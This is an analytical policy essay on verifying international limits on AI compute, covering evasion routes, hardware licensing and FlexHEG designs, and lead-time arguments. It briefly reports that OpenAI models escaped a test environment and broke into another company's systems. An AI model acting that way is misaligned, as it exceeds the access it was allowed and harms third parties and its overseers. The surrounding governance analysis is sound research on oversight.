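# Building the means to verify AI limits before the limits are agreed

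## What it takes to verify a limit on AI, and why some of it may have to come first

Verifying an agreement means checking that a party keeps it, by means the other parties can trust. Arms control has decades of practice at this, but AI governance has almost none, because no rival powers have yet agreed on a binding limit, meaning a legally enforceable rule that restricts the development or use of advanced AI. A number of researchers nevertheless want governments to start building the means of verification now, before anyone has settled what a limit should say or whether there should be one, because some of the work is slow. Chip makers need years to bring a new security feature to market, and an international inspectorate would also need time to hire and train its staff.

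Checking a limit on AI might be possible because the largest models need so much hardware. Developers train and run them on thousands of AI chips, processors made for the purpose, for months on end. An outsider could therefore hope to count the computing work, or compute, that goes into a model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their whole scheme on such counting. They argue that electricity has too many other uses to track, and that data and algorithms take up so little space that searching for them would have to be far more intrusive.

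### A rule two rivals could sign

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every training run above a set amount of compute. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is measured by the number of operations (FLOP) it uses. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 100 days at 40 percent of a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The states could set the threshold there or well above it. Each state would only have to tell the other, in confidence, what it is training at that scale. The rule would not ban any model or require a pause.

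Even this is hard to check. Each state must show that it complies, as the prover, and check that the other does, as the verifier. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the prover says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. If both are true, every large use of compute complies with the rule.

A state could secretly break the rules on training a large model in several ways. It could declare the computation but falsely list it as a weather simulation or as routine customer service. It could describe the run truthfully but skip a condition attached to it, such as a safety test, and hope the verifier does not notice. Both are problems with declared uses. The state could also train the model without declaring the run, using a declared data center, an undeclared one, or chips scattered over many undeclared sites. Skipped conditions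 hardly matter under the bare rule, where declaration is the only duty, but they would matter a great deal once states began to specify what a declared model may contain or do.

A cheater will pick the route with the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that route. Excellent power meters help little if the verifier can't find hidden data centers. A cheater can also split a training run, doing half in a hidden data center and half, unreported, in a declared one, so that each half stays under the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold in the rule.

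Verification also has to protect secrets. A list of who owns large clusters of chips is moderately sensitive, but a full account of what those clusters have computed would include the developers' code and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and hold most of its commercial value. No company would hand that to a rival government. The checks therefore have to run on the sensitive material somewhere both sides trust, and reveal little more than a pass or a fail.

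### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways of verifying limits on AI, which they call layers. A full version of any one could in principle cover every route to cheating, and states could combine several so that one detects cheating that another misses.

| Layer | How it would check the two states' rule | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions inside each AI chip keep a signed record of what the chip has run | Years: new designs, and perhaps replacement of chips in service |
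| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared run | Years for the strongest versions, which need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and the like; trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work and see whether the totals add up | Probably years: unsolved technical problems, then up to millions of sensors |
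| Whistleblower programs | Employees report an undeclared run through a protected channel | Almost none |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Almost none |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden runs through informants, intercepts and hacking | Almost none, for states that already have capable agencies |

Baker and colleagues give no dates for the layers. The "years" in the table are inferred from how much work they list as undone. As of early 2025, they found that most of that work was getting little or no attention.

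Chip features would give the most exact results. They are a type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or beside an AI chip that reports, proves or restricts how someone uses it. Chip features rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it runs. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced related functions. But in the two states' agreement, the prover owns the chips and can spend as long as it likes attacking them, and features of this kind have a mixed record against much weaker attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that carried a high security certification. Many hardware flaws also last as long as the chip does. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each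 would cost $120 billion, and one estimate put Nvidia's shipments of data-center chips in 2023 alone at close to 4 million.

Taps and sensors avoid the worst of this. Engineers can build them separately and keep them simple, and some versions could be added to chips already installed. But they observe the chips from outside, which leaves a margin of error that grows with the number of chips. If power readings accounted for 95 percent of the work done by a million chips, the other 5 percent would equal the work of 50,000 chips, five times as many as in the training run described above.

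The remaining source of evidence is the people involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini, and it is hard for hundreds of people to keep a secret. A determined government would try to manage with a small group of vetted and closely watched staff, which gets easier as AI takes over the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. People still have to build and maintain the data centers, and they could also reveal the secret. Even so, the layers of verification that need almost no preparation are probably weakening, and nobody has finished the ones that might replace them.

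### The lead-time argument

The case for starting early turns on two lengths of time. Lead time runs from the decision to build something until it works at the scale required. Warning time runs from the first broad agreement that a limit is needed to the date by which the limit must work. The argument then goes:

1. Governments may come to want a binding limit on advanced AI.
2. Rival states will not accept such a limit, or will not go on keeping it, unless each can check the other.
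3. Some of the tools for checking have a lead time longer than the warning time.
4. So a government that waits for broad agreement before it starts on those tools will not have them when it needs them. By waiting, it gives up the choice of a verified limit.

The opening premise is deliberately weak, because the argument requires only a "may." The politics of 2026 bear on that premise, and they include both a striking call for preparation and a president who wants no slowdown.

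Rivals plausibly insist on verification, but not in every case. The usual reason, given by Baker and colleagues, is that a state that holds back alone may fall behind strategically while still facing the same dangers from everyone else's systems. Yet states have signed arms agreements that nobody could check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program while it was a party. This is why the premise covers keeping a limit as well as accepting one. Nuclear test-ban talks are better evidence for the premise, because the quality of detection shaped what each side was willing to sign.

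The argument depends mostly on the claim about time, which needs evidence about both lead times and warning time. Lead times are easier to establish. Researchers can find out how long a chip takes to design, how long chips stay in service, how fast technicians could fit monitors to the installed stock (all the AI chips in service at a given moment), and how long earlier treaty bodies needed to train inspectors. Warning time is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe it in advance. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as shocks after which even rivals cooperated deeply and rather quickly. If both judgments are right, a limit on AI would come late and suddenly, perhaps with only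 months of warning. That would be a reason to prepare for a limit even while it looks politically remote.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the premises leave out. The first is that the quick layers will not be enough by themselves. Two frightened governments might well accept whistleblowers, interviews and their own spies for the first year or two, in which case waiting would make verification less precise and reduce their confidence in it, but would not prevent an agreement. The second is that tools built early will fit the rule that the states eventually write. Baker and colleagues think that much of the problem is the same whatever the rule, since the verifier always has to establish which models, data and code the prover used. Amodo, a hardware firm that is building a pilot system of this kind, has an interest in early work. Even so, it concedes in *AI Verification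 is needed for the US & China* that some tools can verify only a single claim, such as that certain chips are answering users and not training anything, and it asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Building early has option value, meaning the value of keeping a choice open until more is known (Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" is a policy of this sort), but only if the tools are usable for the choice that governments end up making.

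### Who is asking, and what answer they have had

The most prominent request for early building came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. They asked the U.S. government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Automated development here means AI systems designing and training other AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) quotes their fear that capabilities will race "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

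The signers want "the option to buy time," which no company or country under competitive pressure can secure alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces their wording. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they do not want a pause.

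A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. By early August, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. Of the first 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, which had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, compared with 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, so the list should not be read as a poll of the industry. The signers' seniority and their employment at directly competing companies are more informative than the total.

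The statement leaves open what "pacing" would involve. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are created in a given jurisdiction. They suggest that the United States might begin with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. In that case, the new tools could first be used domestically, even if no treaty were expected soon.

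Washington has given little in reply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after publication that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. On August 4 a Democratic congressman from New Jersey endorsed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). In mid-September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk went further and called for a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea within days, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president." The July statement had not requested a slowdown, but as far as public reports show, the administration had not taken up what it did request by early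 December 2026 either.

At a Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel doesn't verify anything, but a verifier might use it to send the first query about something odd in a declaration, if declarations are ever made.

There are serious reasons not to build early. The money may be wasted, because the states may never agree, or may agree on a rule that the tools cannot check. Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed compute threshold indefinitely, since chips grow more plentiful and developers need fewer operations for the same result. Tools that work carry risks too. A system that lets a government see what every large data center is computing could come to be used for unrelated purposes,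 a drift known as surveillance creep, and a chip that will not run without a permit gives power to whoever issues the permits. A rival may also refuse any device it did not help design, for fear that it hides a function for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides vet and perhaps develop together, but that would require the rival to start early too.

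## How to work out whether something must be started early

No government has to decide about verification as a whole. It has to decide about a chip feature, a registry or a corps of inspectors, and the answer may differ for each. A planner can take them one at a time, in four steps:

1. List the components that a verified limit would need, including those that only support another component. Inspectors can't train on a meter that nobody has designed.
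2. Estimate the lead time of each. The useful figure is the fastest that a frightened government with plenty of money could manage, because a government that waits will be in that position. Money hires more staff, but it does much less for steps that must follow one another, such as designing, manufacturing and testing a chip.
3. Estimate the warning time.
4. Mark every component whose lead time is longer than the warning time.

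A planner who knows when a limit must work can find the latest safe start by subtracting the lead time from that date. For a limit due on January 1, 2031, work on a component that takes 18 months could wait until July 2029, while work on a component that takes five years should have begun in January 2026. Lead times add up when one component depends on another. If inspectors need a year of practice with the finished five-year component, the latest safe start moves back to January 2025.

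With a lead time of four years and a warning time of one, work must begin three years before the political agreement that would justify it. In practice nobody knows the date of need, so the planner has to choose between starting now and accepting some chance of being late.

To estimate that chance, the planner needs to judge how likely different warning times are. Suppose the chance is 30 percent that the warning will be shorter than six months, 60 percent that it will be shorter than two years, and 85 percent that it will be shorter than four. If the government waits for agreement, a component that takes two years to build has a 60 percent chance of arriving late, and one that takes four years has an 85 percent chance. These percentages are invented, but any decision to wait implies a similar guess.

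### What waiting is worth

A long lead time isn't enough to show that something must be started early, because waiting also has value. Economists first showed this for the irreversible development of wilderness, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

For example, suppose a dam would bring $60 million in benefits, after construction costs, but would destroy a valley. The valley is worth either $20 million or $80 million, with equal chances, and in a year everyone will know which. Its average value is $50 million, so building now has an expected gain of $10 million. A planner who waits will build only if the valley is worth $20 million. Waiting therefore gives a one-in-two chance of gaining $40 million, or $20 million on average, minus whatever the year's delay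 costs.

Economists call the extra $10 million quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, but it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a prospect of learning more.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by building. The firm should therefore build only if it expects the factory to earn more than its cost by some margin, which usually grows with uncertainty. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this option value relates to the older one.

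In both versions, it seems better to hold off on verification. A government that waits will learn whether its rival wants a limit and what the rule is. If no limit comes, it keeps its money.

But some of the information won't arrive by itself. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning," in which the facts come in over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Political facts about AI limits mostly arrive this way, but technical facts often don't. For example, nobody can find out whether a sealed monitor withstands a state's best attackers until somebody builds one and attacks it. Similarly, Crouzet and Eberly note that a drug company learns whether a drug works only by paying for trials. They show that in such cases greater uncertainty can increase investment, because it raises the value of being able to abandon the project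 after a bad result. This is an argument for building prototypes of verification tools and testing them against attacks, but not for installing the tools everywhere.

### Two things that cannot be undone

In the dam example only building is irreversible. With verification, waiting is irreversible too.

A government that builds verification tools can't get its money back. The OECD calls this kind of spending "dedicated" investment, meaning investment in equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Technical standards can be just as hard to reverse once chip makers have designed products around them. Waiting saves the money, but the government may lose the option of a verified limit if the limit has to take effect before the tools are ready. Charles Kolstad described the same conflict for climate policy in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country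 also can't recover what it spent on equipment to avoid them if it turns out not to need that equipment. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to wait. The government has to compare the two losses and judge which it is more likely to regret.

When a project takes years to build, more uncertainty can be a reason to start sooner. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange modeled this for firms in 1996. For example, a developer may be deciding whether to build an office tower that takes five years. If rents become more volatile, both a boom and a slump in year five become more likely. The developer can limit the loss in a slump by abandoning the project, but can profit from a boom only if the tower is ready. A developer who waits for the boom before breaking ground will open five years later, perhaps in the next slump.

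*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* modifies their model so that it can be solved exactly. With a short lag, uncertainty discourages investment, as usual. With a long enough lag, the profit level that triggers investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. The longer the lag, the wider the range in which more uncertainty encourages investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* contains a stronger result for a special case. If the lag exceeds a certain threshold and the firm doesn't discount the future, its best plan is the same as it would be if the future were certain.

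These are models of firms facing uncertain markets, and a treaty is not much like a rental market. The result in the tower example also depends heavily on the ability to abandon the project. A government can close a research program quickly, but it can't easily remove a function from millions of chips that other people own, or make an agency forget how useful the function was. So the research on construction lags supports an early start most strongly where stopping is easy.

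The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. People usually cite the dilemma as a reason to act early on AI. It also applies to monitoring systems, because their builders know least about the side effects when the design is easiest to change.

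### A simple test

A rough inequality brings these considerations together. Start now if

p × s × (1 − q) × V > C + M

where

- p is the chance that governments come to want the limit;
- s is the chance that, if they do, the warning time is shorter than the lead time;
- q is the chance that the tool proves useless even so, for example because it doesn't fit the rule or the rival rejects it;
- V is the value of having a working tool in time;
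- C is the extra cost of starting now;
- M is the expected harm from misuse of the tool.

Suppose that p = 0.2, s = 0.6, q = 0.5, V = $100 billion and C = $1 billion, and that nobody could misuse the tool. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $6 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion cost, so the government should start. If the other numbers stay the same, it should start even if it thinks a limit is fairly unlikely, as long as p is above about 3.3 percent.

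Now let M be $8 billion, which could represent a 4 percent chance that a future government uses the tool to do $200 billion of damage. The right side rises to $9 billion and the answer reverses. The break-even point is an expected harm of $5 billion.

| Case | Expected benefit | C + M | Start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, no misuse | $6 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Expected misuse of $8 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | No |
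| Quick component, s = 0.05 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| Tool very likely useless, q = 0.95 | $0.6 billion | $1 billion | No |

The test is simplified, and its numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a defensible figure for V, which should include only what the tool adds to the quick methods two governments could use instead, such as interviews and national intelligence. The test also treats a late tool as worthless, although a monitor that arrives a year after the limit takes effect might still save the agreement. Finally, it compares starting now with not starting, but a government could also pay for a cheap first stage and decide about the rest later.

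It is easy to leave out of q the possibility that even an immediate start would be too late, and this omission matters more than those above. A short warning time helps the case for starting now only if starting now would be soon enough. If the limit must work in two years, a tool that takes four years to build will be late whether work begins today or after the agreement.

Even with these faults, the test is useful in an argument because people have to say which number they disagree about. An official who thinks a treaty is unrealistic will set p low, and an engineer who expects the rule to change will set q high. A civil libertarian may accept every number on the left and still refuse because of M.

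### Is a 95 percent chance of waste acceptable?

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reach a much more sweeping conclusion. They want governments to avoid restrictive AI rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later, and to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on doing so. Their case starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
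2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society can't wait until the systems exist.

The fourth assumption is another form of the lead-time argument. Winter and Bullock support it by noting that it takes a long time to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways to test models and share information. The evidence on AI progress that came out in November 2026 makes the first assumption easier to accept.

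The other two give less support to verification than one might expect. A government will have to oversee its own companies, but that doesn't mean it will agree on a limit with a rival, so p has to be justified separately. Winter and Bullock themselves think a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future and would be a bad idea anyway. Deep uncertainty about AI also makes it uncertain which tools will fit, which raises q.

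A rule can go out of date quickly. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1, which was then state of the art. The governor had vetoed the bill, but a monitoring system built around its threshold would have been measuring the wrong thing.

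Winter and Bullock claim that a measure would be worth its cost even with a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted, because the remaining 5 percent would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation." They are right that a measure can be worth funding at those odds. The original numbers in the test already imply a 94 percent chance of waste, since 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.06, and the tool still passes easily. At 95 percent, the expected benefit would be $5 billion for an outlay of $1 billion. For the expected benefit to reach a thousand times the cost, V would have to be $20 trillion. That is a lot to credit to a single tool, though it is less strange if the alternative is mishandling a second industrial revolution.

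They count too few costs for a verification tool. They treat spending as negligible beside the stakes and say that the only costs worth worrying about are costs to innovation, which leaves out misuse. With V at $100 billion and a 5 percent chance of success, $4 billion of expected misuse would wipe out the gain. Raising V doesn't solve this, because the same assumption raises M. The more powerful AI becomes, the more a government could do with control over everyone's chips.

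Some people object that regulators with new powers will imagine problems that call for using them. Winter and Bullock reply that deliberately crippling regulators is short-sighted and that elected officials should supervise them. Restating the case in July, Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise new powers won't be abused, but adds that companies may themselves prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. Winter and Bullock say the danger of concentrated power should seriously constrain what authority governments get, so they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

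This is a fair defense of what they propose, mainly reporting rules, whistleblower protection, model evaluations, better security at AI companies and more expert staff. These measures would be useful under almost any later rule, and most of them give officials little power to abuse. But the list doesn't include chip verification, and a feature that can stop a chip from running is much closer to the emergency powers they left out. White House supervision, one of their safeguards, is also weak protection against a White House that wants to misuse the tool. They themselves describe the US government as apparently abusing its powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

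They see the risk of lock-in clearly in other people's proposals. They warn that regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect," and use this to argue against writing detailed rules early. Instead, they propose rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law. This remedy works better for the legal half of verification than for the hardware, because an agency can rewrite a definition in months, but nobody can rewrite a circuit that is already in a chip.

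They say less about political capital. Their best reply is that their measures are more realistic than a treaty or a moratorium, so even people who want stricter rules should support them in the meantime. That may well hold for reporting rules. An international monitoring program is harder to win support for, and a minister who uses up a year's goodwill on it has less left for anything else. A standard that approves nearly every measure with a 5 percent chance of helping also doesn't help that minister decide which one to fund first. Chip security engineers are scarce too, and a bigger budget won't produce many more of them by next year.

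### How much warning there may be

The number s depends on the warning time, and in November 2026 outsiders got their closest look yet at how fast AI is advancing inside a leading company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the two years before October 2025.

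METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators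 found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

If the rate of AI progress doubles, a level of capability that was four years away becomes two years away. At 1.3 times the old rate it would be about three years away, and at three times the old rate about 16 months, assuming the rate then stays constant. But METR found no bottleneck that would stop the rate from rising further, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the gains could compound, since better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having seen the redacted evidence. The essay's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A planner can give that scenario some weight in the range of possible warning times without believing it.

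METR published a second estimate later in the month, from OpenAI's data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 of OpenAI's models, before the later stages of training, predict unseen text from the company's own code. Their error, called loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That doesn't mean capabilities are growing seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, much of the jump is a one-time catch-up, and a planner shouldn't assume the faster rate will continue. The Anthropic estimate rests on separate data, so this explanation wouldn't undermine it.

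The forecasting record is another reason to allow for short warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Warnings can also come late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but find it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They published that view in November, nearly four months later, a delay that would take up a large part of a short warning time.

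Still, none of these figures measures warning time itself, which begins with a political event. Companies have started to discuss something like a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in loss, which doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The companies' commitments would be voluntary, and no government has agreed to anything, so the warning period has probably not begun. The exchange does affect q, however, because a verifier would have to test the model itself to check a limit on loss, and a tool that only counts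 operations would be of little use.

Faster AI progress raises s, because politicians who finally agree on a limit will probably want it working sooner. But it also makes a slow tool more likely to miss the date even if work starts tomorrow. The case for starting now therefore strengthens most for components that take a year or two to build. For those that take five years, it depends on whether governments would still want the tool if it arrived after the first limit took effect.

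## How long it takes to put verification features into new chips

Features inside the chip are probably the slowest part of a verification system to prepare. Estimates range from two to about eight years for the time between a chip maker's decision to add a feature and the point when most chips in use have it. It would be almost reasonable for a government to wait for an agreement before starting if the process takes two years, but not if it takes eight.

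### What engineers would build

The simplest design is a meter that counts the operations a chip performs. A verifier could add up signed counts from every declared chip and compare the total with the rule's threshold. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data traffic, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware, the low-level software that runs a device.

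An accurate count of the operations chips perform may not match an honest developer's declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A developer who was cheating could give the same explanation to hide the purpose of a third of the chips' work.

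With a usage license, a chip runs only while it has current permission from a regulator or a group of governments. The chip generates a random number, and its owner passes this to the licensor, who signs it. The chip checks the signature and then runs for a set time or number of operations. Since every random number is new, the owner can't reuse an old license. The license can arrive on a physical drive, so the chip needs no internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing. Permission has to expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Licensing helps with verification because the licensor can refuse renewal until the owner reports what the chip has been doing.

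*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the license check over thousands of small authorization blocks across the chip, because a check in one place gives an attacker a single target. Each block holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid license and falls by one with each operation. While the allowance is zero, the block won't do a small job the chip needs, such as routing data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

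The blocks would take up little room on a chip. The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

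If two states agreed only to declare their large training runs, they wouldn't need these blocks. The blocks control whether a chip runs but don't record what it computes, although Petrie thinks later versions could. Using the blocks would bring the dangers of a permit system without supplying the evidence the agreement requires.

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, would supply that evidence. In the version that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described in *Interim Report*, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small separate computer. All data entering or leaving the chip must pass through this computer, now usually called the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a check that would work roughly like this:

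1. The data center's computers declare each step of a job as it happens, including which calculation will change which block of memory.
2. The guarantee processor reads parts of the chip's memory and repeats a random sample of the calculations.
3. Software joins the declarations from all the chips into a map of the whole job and tests it against the rule, for example by counting operations.
4. The guarantee processor signs a certificate that the job complied, without revealing the code or the model.

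One proposal is a guarantee processor that can keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could recheck about 0.5 percent of the chip's work. That is enough if the owner can't predict which calculations will be rechecked. An owner who falsified 1,000 calculations would have a (191/192)^1000 chance of escaping detection, or about 0.5 percent. It is harder to make sure that the memory readings are genuine.

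*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats the ability to block forbidden jobs as optional. Leaving it out makes the chip's enclosure easier to build, because an enclosure used only for verification just has to show an inspector that someone has opened it. If the chip must also enforce future rules, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can bypass those rules.

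### From specification to working chips

Work starts with a specification of what the feature must prove and which attackers it must withstand. The published estimates give no separate time for this stage. It could be slow if rival states had to agree on the specification, but a FlexHEG's guarantee processor is programmable, so diplomats could keep negotiating the rule while engineers built the hardware.

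Petrie and Aarne estimate that the next step, an open circuit design for a guarantee processor, would take 10 to 40 person-years. Ten engineers could do that in one to four years if the work divided evenly, which it rarely does. The enclosure would take another 2 to 10 person-years, and the software to record and check jobs would take at least 28. With a few smaller tasks, their whole program would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years and cost $10 million to $100 million. Much of the work can run in parallel. For example, programmers can test the checking software on programmable network cards before the guarantee processor exists.

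Security testing can also begin early, on prototypes. Petrie and Aarne think a project to develop and attack a tamper-evident enclosure could produce something usable in one to three years. But the last round of tests needs finished chips, because a factory could have added a back door that isn't in the design. Testers would have to take apart a sample of chips and compare the circuits with the design. If they find a flaw in a circuit, the chip has to go through design and manufacture again.

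Little of a chip's manufacture can overlap with its design. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading AI chips would take one to four years, including both design and manufacture. They add that Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules, but that some sources say a major redesign takes three years from design to rollout.

Shipping and installation then take years more, because new chips join a stock of older ones that still work. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne calculate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Adding the time for the earlier steps brings their total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. A chip maker that began in December 2026 would reach that point between August 2030 and late 2034.

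Some proponents of FlexHEGs had hoped to see them deployed at scale by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. That is now close to impossible for features inside the chip. Even if the one-year estimate is right, a chipmaker that started in December 2026 would not ship its first modified chips until the end of 2027.

### How far the estimates are independent

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the earliest detailed estimate. They judged that leading firms could make existing chip features secure enough with 18 months to four years of work. According to Ansari, they allowed a further four years for the features to spread widely enough. Later estimates look broadly similar.

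| Source | What it times | Development | Spread through the stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Hardened security on AI chips | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security | Not separated | Not separated | 2–5 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into leading chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Ansari | The features that treaties most need | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 6 to more than 8 years |

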